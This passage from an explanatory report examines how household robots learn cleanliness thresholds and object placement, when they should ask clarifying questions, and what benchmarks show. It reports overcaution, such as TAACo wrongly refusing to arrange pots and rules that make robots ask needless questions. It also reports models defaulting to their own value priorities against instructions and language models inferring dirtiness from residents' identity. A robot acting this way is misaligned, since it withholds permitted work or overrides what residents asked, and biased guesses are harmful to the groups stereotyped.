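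*In-situ Value-aligned Human-Robot Interactions with Physical Constraints* (Li, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) presents another benchmark, which covers more kinds of chore. It uses 15 activities from BEHAVIOR-1K that involve tidying, cleaning, packing or loading, and attaches a personal preference to each type. The system tested in the paper keeps a written list of preferences, which it draws from a user's instructions and from changes the user makes to its work. In table-tidying tests with everyday objects, its listed preferences had an average similarity of 0.86 to the true ones, compared with 0.39 for a version that did not learn from examples in its prompt.

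Cleaning is one of the four types, but the preferences the researchers spell out are about placement. One user wants objects laid flat on the table, not stacked, and another wants the bed kept clear of anything unrelated to sleep. Neither preference specifies how much dirt may remain.

*LIBERO-PeRM* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026), the most recent benchmark, tests how a robot does the work. It includes 312 tasks for simulated robot arms, most of them with a preference that leaves the basic goal unchanged. For example, a robot putting a mug on the table might also have to keep away from part of the table, turn the handle outwards or use a coaster. The researchers score the task and the preference separately, and the preference counts only if the robot completes the task.

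Without special training, the best control model, π0.5, completed every task that came with a preference about technique, such as how to hold an object, but it scored only 25% for following those preferences. Each attempt can earn 0, ¼, ¾ or 1 for the preference, so π0.5 apparently got ¼ every time.

In *LIBERO-PeRM*, π0.5's overall preference score after training on demonstrations reached 82% in familiar layouts but only 28% when the researchers rearranged the scene. Much of that drop reflected lower ability, since the robot completed only 37% of the tasks in the new layouts. In most tests, the instruction stated the preferences, so the robot didn't have to infer them. The results are therefore good evidence that robots struggle to follow some protected conditions, such as keeping clear of a particular object, even when the instructions state them.

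### How a correction can become too broad a rule

Corrections are useful because people make them anyway. Suppose the robot puts the cast-iron pan in the cupboard and a resident moves it back to the hob. Several rules would explain this:

- this pan belongs on the hob
- all cast-iron pans belong on the hob
- all pans belong on the hob
- the pan should be on the hob tonight, because somebody is about to cook

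A robot that adopts the third rule will cover the hob with saucepans, while one that adopts the first will make the same mistake with the next cast-iron pan. One correction fits all four rules, so the robot has to choose using general knowledge or wait for more evidence. If the resident left a second pan in the cupboard, that would rule out "all pans", so the robot should learn from what people leave in place as well as from what they move.

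Generalising corrections saves space in systems that store them as text. When the list of preferences in Li, Jiao and colleagues' system becomes too long for the language model, the system condenses it into broader statements about the person. These statements can help in new situations, but they may lose exceptions such as "only on weekdays".

For *Robot Behavior Personalization from Sparse User Feedback*, Patel and Chernova (2024) interviewed five older adults about which household tasks they would give to a robot. One answer was that the robot could pour oil into a pan on the stove but never turn the stove on, because of the risk of fire. The paper's system, TAACo, describes a task by its action and the objects involved, and it could not represent the stove's different role in the two tasks. In another case, TAACo wrongly refused to arrange pots on a shelf because GPT-4, which supplied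 its general knowledge, had associated pots with open flames.

### Can a robot learn scope or a threshold?

TAACo comes closest to learning scope. For each task it chooses between doing it now, doing it later, reminding the user and leaving it alone. GPT-4 first scores the task against concepts such as "makes a lot of noise" or "could cause major damage". A small network, trained only on one user's answers, then predicts what that user would want.

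The five people disagreed a lot, with an average agreement of 0.23 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. After feedback on 40 tasks, TAACo chose correctly 71% of the time, a 16% relative improvement over GPT-4 given the same information. In 9% of cases it performed a task the user didn't want it to do, and most of its other errors were skipped tasks. Patel and Chernova consider skipping a task the safer mistake, which is true for most chores.

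This is good progress on which chores a robot should do, but the sample is small, and the robot also needs to know what each chore includes. A resident who is happy for the robot to clean the kitchen may or may not want it to clean the oven. TAACo could in principle treat "clean the inside of the oven" as a separate task, but something else would first have to divide cleaning the kitchen into such tasks.

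None of the systems described here learns a threshold for dirt. TidyBot's method might, if the examples were about dirt. A resident could say that crumbs by the toaster are fine but sticky patches are not, and a language model could turn this into a rule, though the robot would still have to detect the sticky patches.

A robot that learns its threshold from complaints can also end up cleaning more than the resident needs. Suppose a resident is happy with up to ten crumbs on the counter. The resident sends the robot back when it stops at 20, and again when it stops at 12, but doesn't complain at five. Because the robot adjusts only after complaints, it never tests whether ten would be acceptable. If the resident sends it back once more because guests are coming, it may clean down to two crumbs every day from then on.

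People notice a dirty counter more readily than a counter that is cleaner than it needs to be, so complaints mostly push the robot towards over-cleaning. To correct for this, the robot could sometimes stop slightly earlier than usual and see whether anyone minds. This would be reasonable with crumbs, but not with raw chicken juice, which can make people ill.

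## What should a robot do by default when it knows nothing about the household?

On its first day in a home, a robot has no examples or corrections to learn from, but it still has to decide when to stop. The safest default is to remove food, grease and loose dirt to a level that nearly anyone would accept, put back whatever it moves, and wait for someone to confirm before discarding things, relocating them or cleaning harshly. No existing convention covers all of this, because surveys of where things belong don't address dirt, and professional cleaning standards don't address unfinished activities such as a half-done jigsaw.

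### What most people would do

One option is to put things where most people would. Kant, Ramachandran and colleagues (2022) built the tidying benchmark *Housekeep* on this principle. They paired objects with rooms, such as a salt shaker with a kitchen, and showed the pairs to 372 people. For each pair, ten people sorted the room's surfaces into places where the object would be in a tidy house, places where it would be in an untidy one, and places where it would hardly ever be. A place counted as correct if more than half of the ten said the object would be there in a tidy house.

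For about 90% of the data, people's ratings showed "fair to moderate" agreement, which usually means between 0.2 and 0.6 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers had already dropped the two ratings in every ten that agreed least with the rest. People agreed more about tools and stationery than about fruit, medicines and packaged food, which is a problem for a robot working in a kitchen.

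Kant and colleagues also simulated a robot that had full knowledge of the ratings and the house and always followed the majority. It put every object in a correct place, but on average only about 65% of raters agreed with each placement. A typical task has four misplaced objects. If people's opinions about them are independent, the chance that one person agrees with all four placements is 0.65⁴, or about 18%.

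In *TIDEE* (Sarch, Fang and colleagues, 2022), a simulated robot learned where things belong from virtual houses furnished by designers, instead of from a survey. In a new room, it looked for objects that seemed out of place, moved them and stopped when it could find no more. Human raters preferred the robot's placements to the messy ones 92% of the time. They preferred them to the most common place for that kind of object only 54% of the time, where 50% would be a tie, so a simple list of common places was nearly as good. Against the designers' own layout, the raters preferred the robot's placements 34% of the time.

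Language models can now supply this kind of common sense without special training. In *Using Natural Language for Human-Robot Collaboration in the Real World* (2025), ChatGPT suggested where to store each object on a list using only its general knowledge. *Evaluating Language Models as Spatial Priors for Object-Goal Navigation* (2026) compared two freely downloadable models, Qwen and Gemma, with real homes. The models matched the homes on which room an object belongs in, but not on where in the room it goes. On a measure of how well they reproduced objects' tendency to stand near walls, Gemma scored 0.23 and Qwen 0.03, where 1 means full agreement.

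Stronger models may do better, but they can't remove disagreement between people. Researchers still use *Housekeep* to represent common sense. For example, *Large-Language-Model-Guided State Estimation for Partially Observable Task and Motion Planning* (2026) took its simulated homes from that dataset to avoid favouring its own method.

In the kitchen described earlier, a robot that followed majority common sense would probably put the jigsaw on a shelf, because the raters judged objects in general and not a half-finished puzzle. It would put the cast-iron pan where most people keep one, which would annoy people who keep theirs elsewhere. It would also have no standard for how clean to get the counter.

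### Standards from cleaners and landlords

Professional cleaners do have standards for dirt. APPA, an association of universities and other learning institutions, defines five levels of cleanliness. Michigan Tech, an American university that uses them, describes surfaces at each level roughly as follows:

| Level | Name | Condition of surfaces |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Orderly spotlessness | Freshly cleaned, with no dust, streaks or fingerprints |
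| 2 | Ordinary tidiness | Clean, but a close look reveals dust and smudges |
| 3 | Casual inattention | Obvious dust, dirt and marks |
| 4 | Moderate dinginess | Conspicuous dust, dirt and marks |
| 5 | Unkempt neglect | Heavy dirt that will be difficult to remove |

According to College of San Mateo's *APPA Maintenance Levels*, APPA recommends Level 2 as the reasonable standard. That is a sensible starting threshold for a kitchen counter, since the robot would remove crumbs but could leave a faint smudge. But such thresholds are hard to define in words. For example, the difference between Levels 3 and 4 is whether dust is "obvious" or "conspicuous".

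Spaces4Learning's *APPA'S Five Levels of Cleanliness* (2018) allows up to two days of dust, dirt, stains or streaks at Level 2. That limit would be acceptable for dust on a bookcase, but not for raw chicken juice on a counter.

European standards focus on how to measure cleanliness and leave the required level open. EN 13549, published by the German standards body DIN (2001), covers systems for measuring cleaning quality. Danish Standards describes the framework as a template that leaves room for local and national systems. A related standard from Estonia's standards body, EVS (2012), requires the customer to specify how much dust is acceptable. That suits a company writing a cleaning contract, but a robot has no threshold to use until somebody chooses one.

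Property contracts sometimes set a standard of cleanliness, and it can be very low. In *Witter v Nitschke* (Mulley, 2020), the sellers of a New York house had promised to leave it "broom-clean". The buyers found hair in the bathrooms, crumbs in the kitchen drawers, and cobwebs and a dead fly on a windowsill. They sought $400 for professional cleaning and lost, because the term only required the house to be "free of garbage, refuse, trash and other debris". The judge contrasted this with an earlier case in which sellers had to pay after leaving a full litter box and a basement that reeked of cat urine.

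Some move-out lists are much stricter. Malmstrom Air Force Base's *Move Out Cleaning Checklist* requires counters, cabinets and sinks to be free of caked-on food or grease, and it also covers the oven, fridge and dishwasher. A robot that followed it after every dinner would spend most of the evening cleaning more than necessary.

Neither standard suits a home where people still live. The broom-clean standard would let the robot leave crumbs in the drawers, but it also requires the occupants' possessions to be gone. The Penfield sellers left a few pots and pans, which the judge treated as a breach too trivial for damages. A robot that applied the standard literally would remove the pan, the jigsaw and the post.

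### Taste and the reasonable person

Some contracts require work to meet the customer's satisfaction, and courts have had to decide what that means when the customer is unhappy. Posner (1983), in *Morin Building Products Company, Inc. v. Baystone Construction, Inc*, ruled on the aluminium walls of a General Motors factory. Their finish looked uneven when seen from a sharp angle in bright sunlight. General Motors' representative rejected them, and the main contractor refused to pay the remaining $23,000. The firm that put up the walls sued and won.

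Posner, a US appeals judge, followed a rule that most American courts use. If the dispute is about "commercial quality, operative fitness, or mechanical utility", the test is whether a reasonable person would be satisfied. If it is about "personal aesthetics or fancy", the customer only has to be honestly dissatisfied. Someone who commissions a portrait can therefore reject it because they dislike it, even if experts would admire it. Posner thought a factory wall was closer to the first kind of case.

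According to Posner, courts assume a requirement of reasonableness because it approximates what both sides would have agreed to if they had foreseen the dispute. A robot's default convention is likewise an estimate of what the resident would have said if they had thought of it. The default also has to give way to what people actually say. Posner wrote that if the parties had really meant the representative's private taste to decide, the rejection would have been proper even if unreasonable.

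In the kitchen, the reasonable-person test covers the crumbs on the counter and the fat in the pan. Where the pan belongs and whether the jigsaw stays out are matters of taste, so the robot shouldn't put either away until it learns more. Almost anyone would want the wet wine ring wiped up, but the owner should decide whether removing a faint mark is worth the risk of damaging the marble.

In *Mattei v. Hopper*, a developer had agreed to buy land on condition that he found "satisfactory" leases for a planned shopping centre. Although leases are a commercial matter, Spence (1958) applied the honesty test because they involved too many factors, including rent, length and the tenants' finances. A tidy living room is more like the leases than the factory wall, because people may agree about each cushion and still judge the whole room differently.

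A robot can use the legal test to tell which decisions it may base on general standards, but not to learn anyone's taste. Complaints aren't always a reliable guide to taste either. In the factory case, there was evidence that the replacement walls, which General Motors accepted, had the same striped look in bright sunlight as the ones it had rejected. A robot that treated the first rejection as an exact measurement of taste would have learned a standard that General Motors didn't apply to the replacements.

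### Putting things back

A robot could avoid judging what is tidy by restoring the room to the last state a resident was happy with. Sarch and colleagues tested a simplified version of their system on a benchmark for this kind of task. The robot first walks through a room and records what each object rests on and what is near it. It then sees the room again with some objects moved and has to put them back. If a bowl was on the counter by the sink and is now on the dining table by a lamp, too few of the recorded relations still hold, so the robot returns it.

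In 2022, the system fully restored 2.4% of rooms, while the earlier method it was compared with restored none. The low rate reflects the limits of robots at the time more than any flaw in the idea.

On its first visit to a home, the robot has no approved state to restore. Later, its record may be out of date. Suppose it last saw the kitchen clean on Sunday and somebody started the jigsaw on Monday. Restoring Sunday's kitchen would mean breaking up the jigsaw. The record also has no place for the post, which arrived after Sunday.

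The rule works much better for things the robot has moved itself. If it lifts a fruit bowl to wipe underneath, it should put the bowl back on the same spot, facing the same way. It needs only a picture from a minute earlier to do this. Putting things back also protects a blind resident's arrangement of the kitchen, even if the robot doesn't know anyone there is blind.

### Reversible work first

The last candidate is to do the easily reversible work first and wait for confirmation before doing the rest. The break-even rule from the start, *p* > *b* / (*a* + *b*), shows why this suits a robot that knows nothing about a household. Such a robot has only general rates to go on, and for most decisions about belongings these are far below the 99.5% needed to discard a letter.

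The *Housekeep* figure gives a rough idea of what this means for moving objects. If a random resident agrees with the majority's placement 65% of the time, moving an object is the better bet only when

*b* / *a* < 0.65 / 0.35 ≈ 1.9

The robot should therefore move an object only if a wrong move would be less than about twice as bad as leaving the object where it is. It could move a stray cushion, which takes seconds to put back, but it should leave a set of keys, because searching for them for ten minutes is much worse than seeing them on the table.

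For the kitchen, this suggests the following order:

| When | Type of work | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| First | Hardly anyone would want the old state back | Wash the plates, wipe up the crumbs, blot the wine with a damp cloth |
| Next | Easy to notice and undo | Push in the chairs, straighten the pile of post where it lies |
| After someone confirms | Hard to notice or undo | Move the pan to a cupboard, box the jigsaw, throw out a letter, bleach a stained chopping board |

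Whether an action counts as "reversible" here depends on whether someone might want the earlier state back and how easily they could get it. Wiping up crumbs can't be undone, but that doesn't matter because nobody wants the crumbs back. Moving the pan is easy to undo only if the owner can find it.

*RobotValues* (Han, Kim and Jo, 2026) describes a household scene where this distinction matters. A robot is clearing a storage area into bins for donation or disposal, and a woman has stopped to look through a box of mementos. The robot could sort the other boxes into piles in the same room and fill the bins once she has decided. It would still make most of the space she needs without giving anything away.

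Waiting for an answer by default can itself do irreversible damage. Wine is acidic and keeps etching the marble while the robot waits, so the robot should blot it at once and leave only the stain for later. Food left out can also spoil, so the robot may have to put it in the fridge before anyone confirms.

People may also object that they got a robot to avoid making these decisions, and a pile of undecided objects left after every chore is itself clutter. The resident who dislikes clutter would say the robot had stopped too early, but can correct it with a sentence, whereas the owner of a jigsaw that the robot broke up has to start again. The argument for waiting is strongest on the first few visits and weakens as the robot learns.

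### What a location can tell a robot

A home's location is good evidence about the building and the local rules, which affect everybody at the address. Local recycling rules determine which bin the wine bottle goes in. In an area with hard water, droplets leave limescale, so it makes sense to dry the taps. American shops generally sell washed eggs that need refrigeration, while many European shops keep unwashed eggs on an ordinary shelf, so an egg carton on the counter may be out of place in Chicago but normal in Madrid.

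Location is much weaker evidence about how clean people want things. In the dishwashing experiment described earlier, water use varied far more between individuals than between national averages. Even a large regional difference may not affect what the robot should do. In the A.I.S.E. survey, use of disinfectants and similar products ranged from 59% in the Nordic countries to 93% in the UK and Ireland. Even if these were the chances that a resident wants the counter disinfected tonight, knowing the region would change the robot's decision only if the break-even point lay between them. If it were 20%, the robot should disinfect in both regions, and if it were 95%, in neither.

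The survey's answers about kitchen surfaces suggest that the true chances are probably lower. A bottle of disinfectant next to the sink would be better evidence than the country, and a sealed marble counter with a care label would be better still.

### Guessing from who lives there

Guessing a standard from a resident's identity is riskier. Azeem and colleagues tested how two language models, GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B, would use such information. Their prompt took the viewpoint of a household cleaning robot deciding whether its owner wants the house "very clean", "moderately clean" or "acceptable". They added a description of the owner, such as a nationality, religion, disability or age group, and measured the probability that the model assigned to each answer. They classed "acceptable", the lowest level, as the harmful answer. A robot that acted on it would clean less for some residents because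 of who they are.

The strong effects reported came from a similar prompt, in which an office-cleaning robot predicts whether a person's room is clean, acceptable or dirty. GPT-3.5 rarely gave "dirty" a probability above zero, but gave it at least 80% for people described as having ADHD, as children, teenagers or young, or as "Gypsy". Mistral gave "dirty" a probability above 50% only for a Black person.

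The details suggest that the models were repeating associations between words. They were biased against "Gypsy" people but not "Romani" people, although both words refer to the same group. Combinations of characteristics also gave inconsistent results. GPT-3.5 predicted a dirty room for a white man with ADHD but not for a Black man with ADHD. Mistral gave "dirty" a probability of about 50% for a Black autistic man and 20% for a white autistic man.

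The models had to choose one of the three answers and could not reply that the description was irrelevant. Both models are also old, so these figures don't show how often a current model would make the same guesses.

Even an accurate model would be a poor basis for this default because, as Azeem and colleagues point out, identity doesn't cause a preference for cleanliness, and requirements vary within every group. Designers can avoid the problem by withholding personal descriptions from the part of the system that sets thresholds. Residents can still use such information themselves. If someone explains that they are blind and need the tins to stay in order, the robot can follow that instruction without guessing.

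### When two residents disagree

A robot may know what everyone in the home wants and still need a default, because residents disagree. Suppose that, of the two people in the earlier example, the cook accepts up to 20 crumbs on the kitchen counter and 10 on the study desk. The one who dislikes clutter accepts up to 4 on the counter and 2 on the desk. The kitchen is mainly the cook's room, and the study belongs to the other resident. The cook asks the robot to clean both rooms.

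| Rule | Crumbs left on the counter | Crumbs left on the desk | Who is satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter resident | 4 | 2 | Both, in both rooms |
| Average | 12 | 6 | Only the cook |
| Person who asked | 20 | 10 | Only the cook |
| Owner of the room | 20 | 2 | The cook in both rooms, the other only in the study |

Averaging the residents' standards can make the robot do extra work without satisfying anyone else. If it leaves 12 crumbs on the counter, the cook is satisfied and the other resident isn't, just as with 20. The best argument for averaging is that the stricter resident may be less annoyed by 12 crumbs than by 20.

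The stricter rule satisfies both people and adds little work when the difference is a few wipes. But it lets one person set the standard for everybody, and it gives anyone who wants a cleaner home a reason to exaggerate. It also adds a lot of work if the stricter resident wants the oven scrubbed every night.

Following the person who asked is simple and respects their request. But the robot would then finish the same kitchen differently depending on who asked, and if each resident corrects the other's result, it could keep moving the pan back and forth. Following the room's owner works well for a private study or bedroom. Most kitchens have no single owner, though, and the other resident may dispute that this one is the cook's.

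The rules for crumbs don't settle what to do with belongings. For example, a robot can't average "on the hob" and "in the cupboard". A better default is to let each object's owner decide, and to respect all residents' protected conditions. The jigsaw then stays if either person wants it to. Taken to an extreme, this rule would let one person fill a shared room with things that nobody may touch. A robot has no good way to settle that dispute, so the residents would have to.

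### How current models handle conflicting values

The robot has to follow whatever the residents agree on, even when it would have chosen differently. Han and colleagues tested this with 8,707 generated household images, each with about seven possible actions. One scene shows water spilled in a hallway and a woman crying against the wall. The robot could mop the floor first, for safety, or comfort her first. Language models wrote the scenes and labelled the value each action served.

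The researchers gave the scenes to ten vision-language models, mostly small ones that robotics researchers use. By default, the models tended to favour safety and accommodation, which includes fitting in with people's routines, and chose privacy less often. This could matter for the post in the kitchen, because a robot may have to read the letters to separate important ones from junk mail.

The researchers then told each model which value to put first. The models picked a suitable action 65% to 80% of the time when that value matched their default choice, but only 13% to 25% of the time when it conflicted, which is about what random choice would achieve. Misunderstanding the actions explains only part of this drop, because accuracy in conflicting cases was still only 16% to 29% when a model had correctly identified which value an action served.

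After training on other scenes from the same dataset, one small model improved from 18% to 78% in the conflicting cases. Some of that gain may come from learning how the dataset labels values, but smaller gains on two other sets of questions suggest that some of it was more general. Sarch and colleagues had earlier changed a default with much less training. Their system initially gave an alarm clock on a desk about a 10% chance of being out of place. After brief retraining on a sentence describing that arrangement as wrong, the figure rose to about 70%.

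The *RobotValues* result is a reason to be cautious about relying on a prompt to change a robot's defaults, but it may not apply directly to ordinary instructions. The models had to work out which action served a value such as privacy, while a resident would be more likely to say "don't read my letters", which leaves much less to interpret.

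## When should a robot ask, and what should it ask?

A robot should ask when the answer could change what it does next and the expected benefit outweighs the interruption. A clarification question is also the most direct way to settle part of the completion standard, such as how clean a household wants its counter. But existing systems mostly ask which object or place a person means, and rarely ask when the work counts as finished.

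### Stop, continue or ask

Suppose the robot has wiped the counter once and doesn't know whether the household is strict. Let *p* be the chance that it is. Stopping now costs 10 if the household is strict, because somebody comes home to a counter they consider dirty, and nothing if it isn't. Continuing costs 2 either way, in time and wear. Asking costs 1 and reveals the answer, and the robot then continues only if the household is strict. The expected costs are:

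- stopping: 10*p*
- continuing: 2
- asking: 1 + 2*p*

Asking is better than stopping when 1 + 2*p* < 10*p*, which means *p* is above 0.125. It is better than continuing when 1 + 2*p* < 2, which means *p* is below 0.5. The robot should therefore stop if *p* is below 0.125, ask if it is between 0.125 and 0.5, and continue if it is above 0.5.

The robot may also be able to use one answer for many visits. If it uses the answer for ten, the penalty for asking is only 0.1 per visit, and asking is the best choice for any *p* from 0.0125 to 0.95.

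| Chance that the household is strict | Stop | Continue | Ask | Ask, with one answer serving ten visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 | 2 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| 20% | 2 | 2 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| 40% | 4 | 2 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| 70% | 7 | 2 | 2.4 | 1.5 |

In decision theory, the value of information is the expected saving from an answer before subtracting the cost of asking. Here it is highest at *p* = 0.2, where stopping and continuing have the same expected cost. The best choice without asking has an expected cost of 2, and a free answer would reduce that to 0.4, so the answer is worth 1.6. If the resident is on the phone and an interruption would cost more than 1.6, the robot shouldn't ask about this one wipe, however unsure it is.

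The calculation assumes that answers are truthful, stable and understood. A resident may describe the standard they think they ought to have, or may say "just a quick clean", which the robot could take to mean one wipe when they meant three. At *p* = 0.2, asking stops being worthwhile if more than about 19% of answers lead the robot to the wrong choice. Stability matters most for the last column of the table, because an answer given on the day of a dinner party would be wrong for most of the next ten visits.

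Asking also helps only if somebody replies. If an unanswered message is as annoying as an answered one, then at *p* = 0.2 the robot should ask only if the chance of a reply is above 62.5%. If no reply comes, the robot has to fall back on a default.

Even when a mistake would be serious, a robot should ask only if the answer would save more time on average than the question takes. In the earlier example, throwing away a letter that somebody needed wasted 200 minutes, and leaving a junk letter by the door wasted one. If a letter is 90% likely to be junk, leaving it wastes 0.9 minutes on average, which is the most an answer could save. A question that takes a minute isn't worth asking about one letter, but it would be for a pile of ten.

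### Working out what an answer is worth

The costs and probabilities in the counter example are invented, and a real robot would have to estimate them. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, had language models do this in four steps:

1. List what the user might want, with a probability for each possibility.
2. Propose several questions with a fixed set of answers, such as yes or no.
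3. Predict the likely answers to each question and how much each answer would improve the final decision.
4. Subtract the cost of asking, then ask the best question if its net value is positive. Otherwise, act.

This method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, across guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and online shopping. The tests did not include robots. One alternative was to ask whenever the model's confidence fell below a fixed level. That rule ignores the stakes, so it requires the same confidence for a crumb as for a letter.

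The method still needs a number for how much to penalize each question. Dong and colleagues tried several values but didn't measure how much a question bothers people.

An answer can also be informative without being useful. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent choosing between two flights on the same airline. Asking which airline the user prefers would reveal something about them but wouldn't help the agent choose, whereas asking when they have to arrive might.

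CLEAT estimates a question's value by simulating the rest of a task several times from the same point, with and without the question, and comparing the results. A small model learns to predict the difference, while the agent learns to use the answers better. CLEAT succeeded 63.7% of the time on a travel-planning test, compared with 50.5% for the best alternative. On a test of recognising incomplete instructions, it scored 84.0% against 77.5%.

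The users in these tests were simulated, and a home robot can't clean the same dirty counter twice to see whether a question helped. But CLEAT's measure is still relevant to robots, because it counts an answer only if the agent can use it. A robot that can't detect grit, for example, gains little from learning that the resident wants none.

### Asking when several actions are plausible

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced an influential rule for when to ask that doesn't require rating how bad each mistake would be. In KnowNo, its system, a language model writes four possible next actions, labelled A to D, and the program adds E, "an option not listed here". The model gives each letter a probability, and the robot keeps every option above a cut-off. If one option is left, the robot acts. If several are left, it asks the person to choose.

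The cut-off comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method for producing sets of answers that contain the right one at a chosen rate. The researchers first collect *N* example situations in which they know the correct option, and give each a score:

score = 1 − the probability the model gave to the correct option

They then sort the scores from lowest to highest. To limit errors to a share *ε*, they take the score at position (*N* + 1)(1 − *ε*), rounded up, and call it *q*. In a new situation, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − *q*. This guarantees that:

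P(the correct option is in the set) ≥ 1 − *ε*

With 400 examples and an error limit of 15%, *q* is the 341st score. Suppose it is 0.8, so the cut-off is 0.2. Someone tells the robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and there is a plastic bowl and a metal one. If the model gives the plastic bowl 55% and the metal bowl 35%, both stay in the set and the robot asks. If it gives them 85% and 5%, the robot picks up the plastic bowl.

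The guarantee doesn't require the model's probabilities to be accurate, because a worse model gets a lower cut-off, which makes the robot ask for help more often. On office-kitchen tasks, KnowNo asked for help 67% of the time with Google's PaLM 2 and 86% of the time with the weaker GPT-3.5. The robot using PaLM 2 completed 76% of these tasks, compared with 51% when it never asked. A simpler way of choosing the set of candidate actions had about the same success rate but needed help 81% of the time.

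The guarantee depends on new situations resembling the examples, and on the person answering faithfully. It also limits the overall error rate regardless of how bad each error is, so a robot could stay within a 15% error limit while making all its mistakes on letters.

### Why "how clean?" is a poor multiple-choice question

KnowNo suits choices between separate options, such as two bowls, but a cleanliness threshold can fall anywhere on a continuous scale. The closest case in Ren and colleagues' work was an instruction to move "a few blocks", where the robot had to settle on a number. The table held only a few blocks, so there were only a few possible answers.

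If the options were 20 levels of crumbs with a probability of 5% each, none would reach a cut-off of 20% and the set would be empty. Broader options such as "spotless", "clean" and "good enough" would avoid this, but they don't specify how clean the counter should be. Conformal prediction's guarantee would cover only the label, so even if the robot correctly recorded that the resident chose "clean", it could still leave the counter in a different state from the one the resident meant.

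Some versions of conformal prediction give a range of numbers instead of a list of answers. A robot might learn that the household's limit is probably between 4 and 20 crumbs. But it would need examples of real people's limits to calibrate the range, and such data are scarce. With a range, the rule "ask if more than one answer is possible" would also make the robot ask almost every time. It would do better to ask only if the limits in that range would lead it to act differently, and if the difference matters enough to justify the interruption.

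### What current systems ask about

*APRICOT* (Wang, Chin and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that uses part of this idea to put food in a fridge after seeing two examples of how the user does it. A language model generates five preferences that would explain both examples, and the system makes a plan for each. It then looks for a plan that would do nearly as well under each likely preference as the best plan for that preference. If it finds one, it stops asking questions, even if it hasn't determined which preference is right. For example, the robot doesn't need to ask where the yoghurt goes if today's shopping is all vegetables.

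If no plan is good enough, APRICOT asks the yes-or-no question that it estimates will most reduce its uncertainty. In 100 test cases, it found a preference equivalent to the user's 58% of the time, after an average of 2.15 questions. A method that asked no questions succeeded 35% of the time. Another method, which let a language model run the whole conversation, succeeded 39% of the time and asked more than three times as many questions as APRICOT. A language model played the user in these tests, so the answers may have been more consistent than a real person's.

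In *Ask-to-Clarify* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a real robot arm received vague instructions such as "put the fruit on the plate" with several kinds of fruit in view. It asked which one the person meant and then carried out the task. It succeeded in 82.7% of trials across 11 tasks, compared with 79.1% for a leading control model that received the full instruction from the start, so having to ask lowered the system's success rate little, if at all.

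The same researchers found that teaching a robot to move can make it lose its ability to ask. When they also used movement data to train the part of the system that held the conversation, the robot could no longer resolve vague instructions and failed every task. They solved this by leaving that part unchanged while training the rest.

*CIRRA* (Zhang, Nan and colleagues, 2026) studied requests that arrive while the robot is busy. Its system asks if it can't tell which action the person wants or where, and offers a short list of likely answers. In 120 written test cases, the system had to decide whether to fit the new job into the current one, leave it until later, interrupt the work or ask. It chose correctly 74.2% of the time. With a larger language model this rose to 91.6%, though the same model reached 87.5% when simply told to choose.

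Asking was the right choice in 21 of the 120 cases, but nine of those came from a rule that vague destinations always need a question. Under this rule, a robot that hears "The kitchen recycling goes out too" has to ask where "out" is. A housemate would probably take it to the bin, so a robot that did well on this test might ask too much at home.

In one of the cleaning cases, "Clean up the mess when you can", the system would ask what or where the mess is, but not how much of it to remove.

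*ZeroHero* (Sorokin, Volovikova and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to having an agent ask about completion. It removes details from requests in a simulated household, such as the destination, the number of objects or the required treatment (cleaning, heating or cooling). The agent could ask up to eight questions, so it could find out that an object had to be clean before it went in the cupboard. After learning from a larger model's successful attempts, one very small language model completed 67.2% of the tasks. The tasks did not include degrees of cleanliness.

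| System | What it can ask | Part of the completion standard |
|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | Which bowl, which side, how many blocks | Scope and target state |
| APRICOT | Whether a kind of food belongs in a certain place | Target state |
| Ask-to-Clarify | Which fruit, cup or block | Scope |
| CIRRA | Which action, and where | Scope and target state |
| ZeroHero's household agent | Where, how many, and whether to clean, heat or cool | Scope and target state |

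None of them asks about a threshold for dirt.

### Guessing instead of asking

General-purpose models often don't ask even when they should. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel and colleagues, May 2026) tested six vision-language models on 6,069 instructions that a robot shouldn't carry out as given, because they were either impossible or unclear. A model passed if it abstained, which could mean asking a question or saying it wasn't sure.

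The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, abstained 39.0% of the time. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, which Google designed for planning robot actions, abstained 16.5% of the time. Models did best when the object was missing, abstaining 41.3% of the time on average. When several objects fitted the description, models abstained only 2.6% of the time and otherwise usually picked one. Giving GPT-5.4 more time to reason made it abstain less, perhaps because the extra reasoning produced more ways to justify a plan.

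One category covers matters of taste, such as "Hand me my favorite drink" when several drinks are in view. GPT-5.4 sometimes treated words like "favorite" and "ugliest" as properties it could see in the picture. A robot could make the same mistake with "clean enough" if it inspected the counter instead of asking the person who will use it.

On a sample of 1,000 instructions, telling Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 when to abstain and showing it examples raised its abstention rate from 18.2% to 93.6%. The low scores may therefore reflect the models' default behaviour more than their ability to recognise when to abstain. But every instruction in the benchmark called for abstention, so a robot that refused to do anything would have scored 100%. The results don't measure how often the new prompt would make a robot ask needless questions.

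*CATWAY* (2026) is better designed to measure this, because its 873 household items include clear instructions as well as ambiguous ones. In 171 matched pairs, the ambiguous version could refer to two or more objects. It leaves out choices between interchangeable pieces of tableware, since a sensible assistant would just pick one. The same reasoning applies to thresholds. If one more wipe takes two seconds and does no harm, the robot should wipe without asking.

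### Four ways to ask about a threshold

A robot that does need to ask how clean the counter should be could do it in several ways:

| Form | Example | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open question | "How clean do you like the counter?" | Can bring up things the robot hadn't considered | The answer may be too vague to use |
| Two photographs | "Is the first one good enough, or should I spend ten more minutes and get it like the second?" | Shows the choice without relying on words | Leaves out grit, smell and stickiness |
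| Proposed stopping point | "I'd stop here. There are a few crumbs by the toaster. Is that all right?" | Concerns the actual counter | People may agree just to end the conversation |
| Review after the work | "I've finished. Was anything not clean enough, or cleaner than you needed?" | The resident can inspect the result at a convenient time | Comes too late to prevent damage |

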